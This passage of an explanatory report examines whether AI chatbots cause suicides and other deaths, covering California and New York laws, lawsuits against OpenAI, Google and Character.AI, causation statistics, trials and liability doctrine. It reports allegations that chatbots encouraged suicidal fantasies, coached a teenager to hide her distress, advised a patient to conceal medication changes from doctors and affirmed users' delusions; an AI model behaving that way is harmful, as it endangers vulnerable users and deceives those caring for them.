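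Referral is the only response to a suicidal user that either law names. Neither requires human review, an alert to a parent or a call to the police. California's annual count, like OpenAI's count in the Raine case, records how often a hotline number appeared but not whether anyone called it. A company whose chatbot sent a man seven hotline messages and resumed the fantasy after each would report seven referrals.

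SB 243 goes further than New York's law in that its duty to prevent harmful content also covers what the chatbot writes after the referral. If SB 243 had been in force when Gavalas died, his father could have argued that Gemini's messages about dying breached this duty, no matter how many times Gemini mentioned a hotline. The law requires a company to maintain a protocol but does not specify how well the protocol has to work, so it is uncertain how much the duty requires.

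A lawsuit from November 2026 may help to settle that. According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, a 13-year-old girl was exchanging thousands of messages a month with Google's AI Mode on a school laptop by March 2026. The lawyers allege that it diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress, and that neither her parents nor her school received an alert. One of her claims is under California's law, which does not require alerts, so the missing alert will not be enough to win that claim. Her lawyers would first have to show that AI Mode, which came to her as part of a search engine, is a companion chatbot, which the law defines as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. They would also have to show that Google lacked an adequate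 protocol against the messages themselves.

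## Whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot

A company can break its own rules, ignore its own flags and violate a state law without having caused a death. Whether it caused one depends on what would have happened with no chatbot, or with one that behaved better, and these two comparisons can give different answers. A lonely man might do worse with no chatbot than with a flattering one, but do best with one that told him when he was wrong. In the Raine case, OpenAI's defence that Adam had been suicidal for years is mostly about what would have happened without a chatbot. His parents' claim that ChatGPT should have stopped the conversations is about what would have happened with a better one.

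### Information that was available elsewhere

In April 2025 a gunman killed two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, and wounded several other people at Florida State University in Tallahassee. According to chat logs reported in the press, Phoenix Ikner, the man accused of the shooting, had asked ChatGPT about weapons and timing, and it answered a practical question about the gun shortly before the shooting began. Florida's attorney general opened an investigation, and in May 2026 Chabba's widow sued OpenAI. The company responded that ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal.

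If that is right, without ChatGPT the gunman would have had to spend some time with a search engine. Someone who already has a weapon and a target is unlikely to give up because one program won't answer him, so the argument is fairly strong that the attack would have happened anyway. The argument is weaker that the attack would have gone the same way, because information that is available somewhere still takes time to find and understand, and a person who needs an answer within minutes may not find it. That could change how many people get hurt.

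Research on suicide prevention gives some reason to take such delays seriously. When a lethal method becomes harder to obtain, total suicides often fall, because many people do not switch to another method. A chatbot's refusal probably has a smaller effect, since information is easier to replace than an object, but it may still have some.

OpenAI's response also does not address the second comparison. A search engine receives separate queries, whereas a chatbot can receive the whole sequence in one conversation. A better safeguard might have recognised the sequence and passed it to a reviewer, whose decision would not have depended on whether the individual answers were on the internet.

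The argument that the harm would have happened anyway is weakest when a chatbot tailors its advice. The woman who tapered her epilepsy medication with ChatGPT's help died of a seizure in February 2026, and her parents sued OpenAI that October. Her chat logs reportedly show that ChatGPT drew up a plan lasting several weeks, and a leaflet would not contain a schedule written for one patient. Without ChatGPT, she might have seen a doctor or stayed on her existing dose.

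### Who turns to a chatbot

People in distress seek out chatbots, which makes it hard to tell whether the chatbot added to the distress. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German outpatient clinic, cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, though some of these estimates come from surveys that covered only people who already used chatbots. The title of *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people with suicidal thoughts and other serious mental-health problems, suggests that some people turn to chatbots to avoid burdening others. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people with fewer offline friends were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for company.

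A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose 5% of people who don't use companion chatbots are in serious distress, compared with 20% of heavy users. The annual suicide rate is 100 per 100,000 among people in distress and 5 per 100,000 among everyone else, and the chatbot has no effect on anybody. The overall rate would be 9.75 per 100,000 among non-users and 24 per 100,000 among heavy users, or about two and a half times as high. A researcher who did not measure distress would wrongly attribute the difference to the chatbot.

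Prior illness is common in the reported cases too. In *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, more than half of the people who reported on themselves had a psychiatric diagnosis. Defendants cite such histories as evidence that the harm would have happened anyway. But when an illness raises people's background risk, a harmful product can also cause more deaths among them. If a chatbot doubled everyone's risk in the example above, it would add 100 deaths for every 100,000 users in distress and only 5 for every 100,000 others. People with a history of illness could therefore account for most of the deaths the chatbot caused as well as most of the deaths unrelated to it.

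### The deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 8.9 people per 100,000 died by suicide in 2021, down from 9.0 in 2019, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025). (IASP is the International Association for Suicide Prevention.) The latest year in WHO's estimates is still 2021. At 9 per 100,000, a group of 800 million people, the number OpenAI gave for ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025, would have

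800,000,000 × 9/100,000 = 72,000

suicides a year even if ChatGPT had no effect on any of them. At 8.9 the figure is 71,200.

That is nearly 1,400 a week, close to Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. He probably reached his number in much the same way, by applying a general suicide rate to ChatGPT's share of the world's population. If so, his estimate isn't based on a count from OpenAI's records and doesn't show how many of those people had mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

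The figure of 72,000 is a rough estimate. The global rate includes young children, who seldom die by suicide and seldom have ChatGPT accounts, so the rate among users could be higher. According to WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, WHO has to model the figures for 97 of the 183 countries covered, which have about 61% of the world's suicides, because they lack good death registration. Officials also misclassify some suicides as accidents or as deaths of undetermined intent. Rates of 8 to 11 per 100,000 would give 64,000 to 88,000 expected deaths.

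A few dozen reported cases cannot show an excess over this many expected deaths. If the press and the courts linked 60 suicides to ChatGPT in one year, those would be less than 0.1% of the expected deaths. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, and if it lowered the rate by 1%, it would prevent as many. Either effect would be smaller than the uncertainty about the rate. We also could not tell from the 60 cases which effect ChatGPT was having, because they include only the deaths that somebody connected to a chat log and made public.

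Most of the 72,000 would never have discussed suicide with ChatGPT, whereas people in the reported cases usually had. A closer comparison is with the 1.2 million users who, by OpenAI's figures, show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If Litman's estimate for people at high risk applied to them, 36,000 to 48,000 would die by suicide over the next couple of years. If they were only a tenth as likely to die, about 4,000 would. Thousands of families could therefore find suicidal messages to ChatGPT on a dead relative's phone, even if the chatbot had made no difference to any of the deaths.

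This arithmetic explains why such logs exist, but an expected total of 72,000 deaths doesn't rule out that ChatGPT contributed to the death of Adam Raine or Zane Shamblin. Similarly, a hospital may have exactly the 500 deaths expected in a year even though a doctor gave one of those patients the wrong drug. Finding out whether ChatGPT contributed to a death requires examining what it wrote, when it wrote it, and what the person did next.

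### From a population to one person

Epidemiologists have a formula that seems to connect population figures to single cases. The relative risk, RR, is the rate of a harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among otherwise similar people who were not exposed. If 30 in 100,000 exposed people die, compared with 20 in 100,000 unexposed people, RR is 1.5 and 10 of the 30 deaths are in excess of what would have happened anyway. The share of the exposed deaths that is in excess is

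(RR − 1)/RR,

which here is 0.5/1.5, or one third. People often call this the probability of causation, because if nothing distinguishes one of the 30 from the others, the chance that the exposure caused that person's death appears to be one in three.

The formula gives 50% at a relative risk of 2. Civil courts usually ask whether something is more likely than not, so lawyers and some judges have held that population data can prove a claim when the relative risk is above 2. But a flawed comparison can produce a misleading relative risk. The chatbot in the earlier example has an apparent relative risk of 2.46, so the formula gives 59% even though the chatbot caused no harm.

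Prior illness does not appear in the formula. If a chatbot doubles everybody's risk, the result is 50% both for a boy who has had suicidal thoughts for five years and for a boy who has never had any. A long history lowers the probability only if the chatbot has a smaller proportional effect on people who are already ill. The effect may well be smaller for them, but establishing that requires evidence of how chatbots affect such people, which a history of illness alone does not provide.

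Sander Greenland and James Robins, two American epidemiologists, raised a deeper objection in a series of papers including *Epidemiology, Justice, and the Probability of Causation* (2000). The formula counts excess deaths, but an exposure can cause more deaths than the excess.

This can happen, for example, when the exposure also saves people. Suppose that 1,000 users would have died without chatbots, and that chatbots save 300 of them but lead to the deaths of 300 users who would otherwise have lived. Then 1,000 people die with or without chatbots, so the relative risk is 1 and the formula gives zero, even though chatbots caused 300 of the deaths that occurred.

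Counting deaths can also hide a chatbot's effect on their timing. If 100 people would all have died by suicide within ten years, and a chatbot brings each death forward by a year, a researcher who counts deaths over the ten years finds 100 with or without the chatbot. The relative risk is again 1, even though the chatbot affected every death. This matters for suicide because many people who die have been at risk for years, and losing a year with them matters to their families.

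Even a fair comparison gives only a minimum for the probability of causation. A relative risk of 1.5 means that the average probability is at least one third, and it could be much higher. A court that required a relative risk of at least 2 could therefore reject claims that are more likely than not to be true. A relative risk above 2 is safer to use, provided the study was unbiased and the person resembles the people in it.

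The formula cannot yet be applied to chatbots and suicide, because researchers do not have a credible relative risk. A randomised trial is unlikely to provide one. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the suicide rate, from 9 to 18 per 100,000, a trial would need about 260,000 people in each group for a year. Existing trials have measured milder harms, such as loneliness, in far fewer people.

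### What randomised trials have measured

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. At the start and end of the study, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

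In a month-long study by Fang and colleagues, participants who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This widely reported result comes from the part of the study that was not randomised, since participants chose how long to chat. The researchers adjusted for how lonely participants were at the start, but could not do the same for events during the month. For example, someone whose partner moved out in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT more and finish the study lonelier.

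The differences between the randomly assigned groups were small. With usage time held constant, people assigned to personal conversations ended about 0.03 points lonelier, on a scale from 1 to 4, than those who could talk about anything, though they were slightly less dependent on the chatbot. People who began the study one point lonelier than others ended it about 0.88 points lonelier. For most participants, the month with ChatGPT changed little compared with the differences between them at the start, which is roughly what the third explanation predicts.

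However, the trial is weak evidence about people like Adam Raine or Allan Brooks. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with ChatGPT, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, while Brooks spent 10 to 14 hours a day. Loneliness fell a little across the whole sample, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain the change.

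*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) avoided one of these problems by randomising how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found a pattern in the internal activity of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B that they could strengthen or weaken to make its replies warmer or colder. They used it to create five versions, ranging from friendly and eager for closeness to formal and avoiding it. They first confirmed with 297 people that users perceived the versions as evenly spaced and that the model still wrote coherently.

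In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers assigned the versions at random, so lonely people could not choose the warm chatbot. A month of use had no discernible benefit for psychosocial health. That counts against the idea that chatbot companionship is good for people in general, but it does not show that the chatbot harmed them, and these participants also spent only minutes a day with it. No ethics committee would let researchers assign a suicidal teenager to four hours a day with a flattering chatbot, so trials will probably remain least informative about the people in the lawsuits.

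### Treatment, and lives that chatbots may have saved

The best evidence that a chatbot can improve someone's mental health comes from programs built for treatment. Moore and colleagues cite Dartmouth College's randomised trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot, with 210 American adults who had depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used Therabot improved significantly more than similar people on a waiting list, and average symptoms of depression in the Therabot group fell by about half. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when someone seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. Comparison with a waiting list can also make a treatment look more effective than it is, because people who expect treatment soon may put off looking for other help. The trial shows that a supervised, purpose-built chatbot can help, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT does.

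Studies without a comparison group are much less convincing. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) followed 1,284 new users of the therapy chatbot Ash for four weeks. They tracked sleep, satisfaction with life and relationships, and grandiosity, a sensible addition given reports that chatbots have told people they are prophets. They present the results as preliminary support for such tools. But people tend to download a mental-health app when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better four weeks later without it. Three of the four authors list an affiliation with Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash.

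Reviews of the wider literature can also mislead because, as *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* notes in its survey of earlier reviews, some chatbots follow a decision tree and fixed rules. These programs can only give replies that someone wrote in advance, so their record is a poor guide to a model that can compose replies nobody has checked.

The usual evidence that chatbots prevent suicide is what users say. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, 3%, or about 30 people, said it had halted their suicidal thoughts. There is no reason to think they were lying, but the survey has the same faults as the reports of harm. Its participants had chosen to use Replika, nobody followed similar students who had not, and some of the 30 might have called a friend if they had had no chatbot.

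Evidence of benefit is important for policy. If chatbots prevented 1% of the expected 72,000 deaths, they would save about 720 people a year, far more than the deaths in the lawsuits, and a rule that drove suicidal users away could lead to more deaths. But a family can't tell from the number of lives saved whether their relative would have died without the chatbot. In the earlier example of 1,000 deaths, chatbots saved 300 people but also led 300 others to their deaths.

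### Patients and case reports

Psychiatric records cover people whom trials leave out. Danish researchers searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 patients in one region for "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including likely misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. In 38 of these patients, chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. The most common problems were delusions (11 patients), suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

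Thirty-eight patients out of 54,000, or about 0.07%, is too low an estimate of the rate of harm, because doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots and most use would never have reached the notes. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, calls the cases the tip of the iceberg. Thirty-eight out of 126, or 30%, is too high, because a doctor is more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be part of the problem. The same search found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

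The researchers also defined potential harm broadly, including patients who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods, whatever it replied. A patient who received a hotline number would count, although the question shows only that the patient was suicidal. The researchers say they have not documented a direct causal link and do not know how the patients would have fared without chatbots. Østergaard nevertheless thinks there is enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. His warning seems reasonable as advice to patients, since most of them would lose little by avoiding chatbots, but it requires less evidence than proving that chatbots caused harm.

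Individual case reports give more detail on how a chatbot might contribute. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose clinicians thought the chatbot was one of several interacting factors that affected the patient's behaviour, engagement with treatment and deterioration, but not the primary cause of the psychosis. A drug can start an episode, and a chatbot that agrees with the patient's delusions and contradicts the doctors can then prolong it or make it more dangerous.

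Clinicians have also reported groups of such patients. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* reports that a forensic psychiatrist in California evaluated about 30 people in one year who were charged with violent felonies. She said chatbots had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crimes. A psychologist in Tennessee had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions grew during long conversations with AI, some with no history of mental illness.

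Having no history of mental illness is not proof that the chatbot was responsible, though lawyers for the families of Jonathan Gavalas and Mathias Habib stress that neither had such a history. Everyone who develops psychosis has a first episode, and many people who die by suicide have never had a diagnosis. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some will fall ill for the first time while they happen to be using one. The lack of a history is stronger evidence when the chat log shows that a new belief appeared in the chatbot's messages before the user's.

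### Following users for a year

The cohort study *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being, which the researchers attribute to less interaction with other people. The finding fits the argument that a chatbot does harm by displacing friends who might have offered a different view.

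It improves on the MIT and OpenAI trial by covering a whole year of voluntary use by people who wanted a companion. Its main weakness is that 63% of the original participants did not return. If the people who felt worst were the least likely to answer, or the people who felt best had lost interest, results from the remaining 439 could be misleading. The researchers applied a standard statistical correction, but it depends on assumptions about why people dropped out that nobody can fully check.

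The results are also harder to interpret because some people quit. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 no longer used chatbots, and the researchers counted their use as zero. If these people were happier than the rest, quitting may have helped them, or they may have quit because they had found a partner or made friends. Repeating the analysis with only the 331 who had stayed gave consistent results, which is reassuring, but changes in their lives may also have affected how much they used their chatbots.

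This problem recurs in broader surveys of the literature. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that problematic use is associated with symptoms of mental illness. We would expect this association whether chatbots cause the symptoms, the symptoms lead people to chatbots, or both.

### When companies took the chatbot away

A natural experiment is an event that changes some people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Product withdrawals are close to natural experiments. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it for paying users after protests, and withdrew it again in February 2026. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by late November. Each company chose the dates, so a change in users' well-being at the time is unlikely to be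 why they lost access.

Do and colleagues studied 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. They collected posts from each product's Reddit forums and measured how often people expressed loneliness, stress, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress. They used posts from before each disruption, and from unrelated forums, to predict how often people would have expressed these feelings without it. Immediately after the disruptions, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose above the predicted levels. The effects were larger when the company had removed or severely restricted the features that sustained the relationship.

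That is good evidence that losing a chatbot upsets some people, but it is much harder to tell which of the three explanations it supports. People would suffer when the chatbot disappeared if it had been keeping them well, but also if it had made them dependent, just as people feel terrible when they stop taking an addictive drug that was harming them. A rise in distress during the first days fits both accounts, and only evidence from the following months could distinguish them.

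The study may also overstate the typical reaction, because Do and colleagues left out changes that had no documented negative response from users, unless the product had shut down or users had lost access to their companion completely. After a withdrawal, upset users come to the forums to post and contented ones may not bother, which can raise the share of distressed posts even if nobody's state of mind has changed. A post that mentions suicide also does not establish that anyone died.

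Other research on GPT-4o's removal measured attachment to the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protests and found signs of a personal bond in 402 (27%). The posts came from people campaigning to keep the model, so the figure doesn't cover users who were indifferent or relieved. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had tested the protesters' claims about GPT-4o. It compares replies across model generations but does not follow the people who had used the models.

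Deaths would be the most direct outcome to study, but there may be too few of them. Suppose that a million minors lost access to Character.AI, that 6 in 100,000 would ordinarily die by suicide in a year, and that the ban reduced this by a fifth. Deaths would fall from 60 to 48, and a difference of 12 between two years could easily be chance. Suicide attempts are more common, and WHO suggests there may be more than 20 for every adult suicide. With 20 attempts for each death, the same effect would reduce attempts from 1,200 to 960, a drop about five times as large as the variation chance would normally produce. Researchers could look for such a drop in hospital records by comparing 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost the chats, with 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept them.

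The comparison would still have gaps. Many attempts never reach a hospital, and most teenagers in those records would never have used Character.AI, so any effect would look smaller. Some of those who had used it would have moved to another app. An unchanged number of attempts could therefore mean that the chats had been harmless or that the teenagers had found a replacement within a week.

OpenAI had a better opportunity with GPT-4o, because it knew who used the model and how much. In August 2025 free users lost the model for good while paying users got it back, so the company could have compared how the two groups changed over the following months. The comparison would have required surveys or, with consent, health records. Counting suicidal messages would not have been enough, since people might confide less in a model they find cold, even if they felt just as bad.

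When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in February 2026, it could have removed the model from a randomly chosen half of the remaining users first. Everyone was going to lose it anyway, so the ethical objections are weaker than for most experiments on vulnerable people. However, the other half would have had to keep the model until the first group's initial grief had passed, which would probably take several months. If GPT-4o is as dangerous as the lawsuits allege, the users who kept it would have been at risk throughout.

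## How courts and coroners assign cause

A jury in a wrongful-death case must decide about one person from the evidence the two sides present, without waiting for an experiment like that. In an American civil case, it only has to find the claim more likely true than not. Lawyers therefore turn the three explanations into narrower questions about whether the chatbot was defective or its maker careless, and whether that fault caused the death.

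### Defects in manufacture, design and warnings

Most American states apply strict liability to defective products, so the maker is liable for the injuries they cause even if it was careful. *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University, lists three kinds of claim: manufacturing defects, design defects, and missing or ineffective warnings.

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own specification. If a car's design calls for a hardened steel bolt and one car leaves the factory with a soft one, that car is defective, however careful the inspectors were. A chatbot seems to have the same kind of defect if it offers to help with a farewell letter when its rules forbid it to enable self-harm.

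The test for manufacturing defects fits ChatGPT imperfectly. Juries often identify such a defect by comparing the faulty unit with others from the same production line, but everyone who uses a given version of ChatGPT talks to the same model. OpenAI could also argue that its Model Spec is a target for future models, not the design of the current one. But California's definition of a manufacturing defect also covers a product that differs from what its maker intended, which gives families some basis for a claim.

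Google may have given Jonathan Gavalas's father an argument of this kind. CBS News quotes the company as saying that Gemini is designed not to suggest self-harm but that "AI models are not perfect". If so, messages that suggested self-harm departed from the design, and under strict liability it would be no defence that Google built Gemini carefully. The father's lawyers, however, argue that Gemini's behaviour "was not a malfunction".

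A design defect exists when a product meets its specification but the specification is dangerous. California's Supreme Court set out two tests for this in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. The Raines make this claim, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test suits obviously dangerous replies, since few parents expect a homework tool to discuss suicide methods with their son. Ordinary consumers have no expectations about a filter's threshold, so the test is unsuited to judging it.

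Under the risk-benefit test, the family must first show that the design caused the harm. The company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

The lawsuit over Bowen Wan, who died after tapering her epilepsy medication with ChatGPT's help, challenges OpenAI's Model Spec. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' lawyers point out that users cannot override the Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. They argue that OpenAI could have prevented her death by making prescription guidance off-limits too.

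OpenAI says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. It could therefore argue that such a ban would also turn away someone asking whether to take a pill with food. A narrower ban on writing personal schedules for stopping a seizure drug would take much less help away from users, and would probably be a better alternative for her parents to present to a jury.

Part of their case also looks more like a failed safeguard than a bad specification. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* reports that ChatGPT first recommended medical supervision and later allegedly advised the woman to conceal the changes before an appointment. That advice seems unlikely to comply with any version of OpenAI's rules.

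A maker must also warn of dangers that it knew about or could have known about. OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine died, so his parents' claim may depend on when its staff first noticed the problem. A family must also show that a warning would have changed what someone did. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) quotes Mathias Habib's father saying his son would not have touched ChatGPT if he had known of a risk. That may be true, but he is speaking with hindsight, and people often ignore software warnings.

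A negligence claim is about the company's conduct. The family has to show that the company owed a duty of care and did not take reasonable care, but does not have to prove that the product was defective.

A missed detection could support several of these claims, depending on why it happened. If a company's filter alerts reviewers to messages that score above 90%, and a suicidal message scores 70%, the filter worked as designed. The family would argue that the threshold was a design defect, and the company would respond that a lower one would cause more false alarms. If a software fault discarded a message that scored 95%, the system departed from its specification, which is closer to a manufacturing defect. If the message scored 95% and nobody read the alert, the obvious claim is negligence. When a safeguard worked as designed, the family can still bring claims over design, warnings and negligence,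 but not over manufacture.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability covers products, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product. If OpenAI wins this argument, the families can still sue for negligence, but they will have to prove that the company was careless.

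Calling ChatGPT a service has risks for OpenAI too, because people who provide professional services owe professional duties. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, after someone used ChatGPT to conduct a lawsuit. Wan's parents accuse the company of practising medicine without a licence.

The best-known ruling on the question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the case over Sewell Setzer's death. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that Character.AI argued strict liability did not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she dismissed only a claim of intentional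 infliction of emotional distress.

Lawyers disagree about how much the judge decided. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* concludes that she found the app to be a product when the defect is in its design, not in the ideas or expressions within it. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* calls the question open. The first reading is closer to her ruling, but she ruled at an early stage, when a judge must assume that everything the plaintiff alleges is true.

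She also said she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech, a ruling that would have strengthened a defence under the US First Amendment, which protects free speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a page on the case by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and notes that Character.AI had no automatic right to appeal immediately. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* suggests that early wins of this kind may give plaintiffs "false hope".

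### But-for cause and substantial factor

Jurors who find a fault must then decide whether it caused the harm. A fault is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In a defect case, jurors compare what happened with what would have happened if the chatbot had been safer. OpenAI's evidence about Adam Raine's history therefore helps the company only to the extent that it suggests he would have died even if ChatGPT had behaved as his parents say it should have.

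Under the eggshell-skull rule, someone who injures a person with an unusually thin skull is liable for the whole injury, even if an ordinary skull would have survived the blow. A victim's vulnerability is therefore not a defence in itself, but the family still has to show that the defendant's fault made a difference to the outcome.

In principle, the finding is all or nothing. Jurors should find that the fault caused the death if they believe a safer chatbot would more likely than not have saved the person, so a 60% chance is enough and a 40% chance is not. Lawyers pay attention to a relative risk of 2 because, under simple assumptions, it corresponds to a 50% chance that the exposure caused the harm.

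California judges usually ask jurors whether the fault was a substantial factor in the harm. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause, so a jury could find that an illness, a medication and a chatbot all caused the same death. This test is usually about as strict as but-for cause, because judges normally add that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it. The main exception is for causes that were each sufficient alone. If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, neither is a but-for cause, but the people who set them are both liable.

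The same conversations can be a cause of one death and not of another. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and himself. His estate claims that the murder-suicide would not have happened "but for" his relationship with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit because Adams's estate had already sued in state court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, reasoning that the two deaths did not necessarily have the same cause. Jurors might conclude that Soelberg killed his mother because ChatGPT had agreed for months that she was spying, but that he would have taken his own life anyway. Or they might see the suicide as a consequence of the killing.

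### Suicide, crime and the user's own choices

Even a but-for cause may not be enough to establish liability. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that broke the chain of causation between someone else's wrong and the death. They made exceptions when the wrong had left the person unable to control the suicidal impulse, and when the defendant had a special duty to protect the person, as a hospital or a jail does.

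California has another exception. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow said her husband had killed himself after the defendants deliberately harassed and humiliated him. An appeal court held that when someone intends to cause serious mental distress, the victim's suicide does not break the chain of causation, even if he could have controlled the impulse. This gives the Raines another possible reason to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct. But a company that deliberately makes a chatbot agreeable does not necessarily intend to distress its users, so the exception may not apply to the Raines' case.

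OpenAI has a useful precedent in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). A young man killed himself after counselling from pastors at his church, and California's Supreme Court held that the pastors, who like a chatbot were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to professional help or prevent his suicide. The precedent seems strongest against a claim that ChatGPT should have alerted somebody. It seems weaker against a claim that ChatGPT gave a boy information on suicide methods, because that is a claim that ChatGPT made the danger worse.

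Similar arguments apply when a user kills someone else. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues in one of the Florida State University suits that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. OpenAI also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that it could not have known about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because employees reportedly read the user's messages eight months earlier. British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to report that user's violent activity, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

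Misuse is a complete defence only if the maker could not have foreseen it. Otherwise, jurors in California can divide the fault. If they put a family's losses at $10 million and found the person who died 30% responsible, the company's liability would fall to $7 million.

OpenAI's terms of use protect it less than they may appear to. California lets minors cancel most contracts, and its courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to disclaim strict liability for injuries to consumers. OpenAI may still use the terms to show that it warned a user. They are of little use against the families of Suzanne Adams and the Florida victims, because those families are suing over the deaths of people other than the user.

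### What an English coroner has to find

An inquest in England establishes who died and how, when and where they died. By law, the coroner may not word the conclusion so that it appears to decide civil liability. The test of causation is easier to meet than the one civil courts usually apply. The coroner asks whether, on the balance of probabilities, something made a more than minimal contribution to the death.

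The best-known example concerns social media. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017 after seeing a large amount of online material about self-harm, suicide and depression. In September 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that she died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He declined to record a conclusion of suicide, and found that the content had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

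That finding is compatible with two of the three explanations. Walker could accept that she was already ill and that the material made her worse, without deciding whether she would have lived if she had not seen it. If a coroner applied the same test to Adam Raine's chat log and accepted the family's excerpts, a finding of contribution would be quite likely, but it would not establish whether a safer ChatGPT would have saved him.

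Coroners can also send a report to a company or a government department when they believe action could prevent future deaths, as Walker did. Recipients must reply, but the coroner cannot order them to change anything.

Official findings in two chatbot cases are much less informative. The Habib family told LBCI that police investigators in Lebanon named Mathias's long exposure to personalised philosophical discussions with AI as a contributing factor. Police investigators do not hold inquests, and the family's account does not include the standard they used. In the American case, the medical examiner reportedly attributed Bowen Wan's death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. This medical cause does not establish why her seizures returned or who, if anyone, was responsible.

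### Where the cases stood in December 2026

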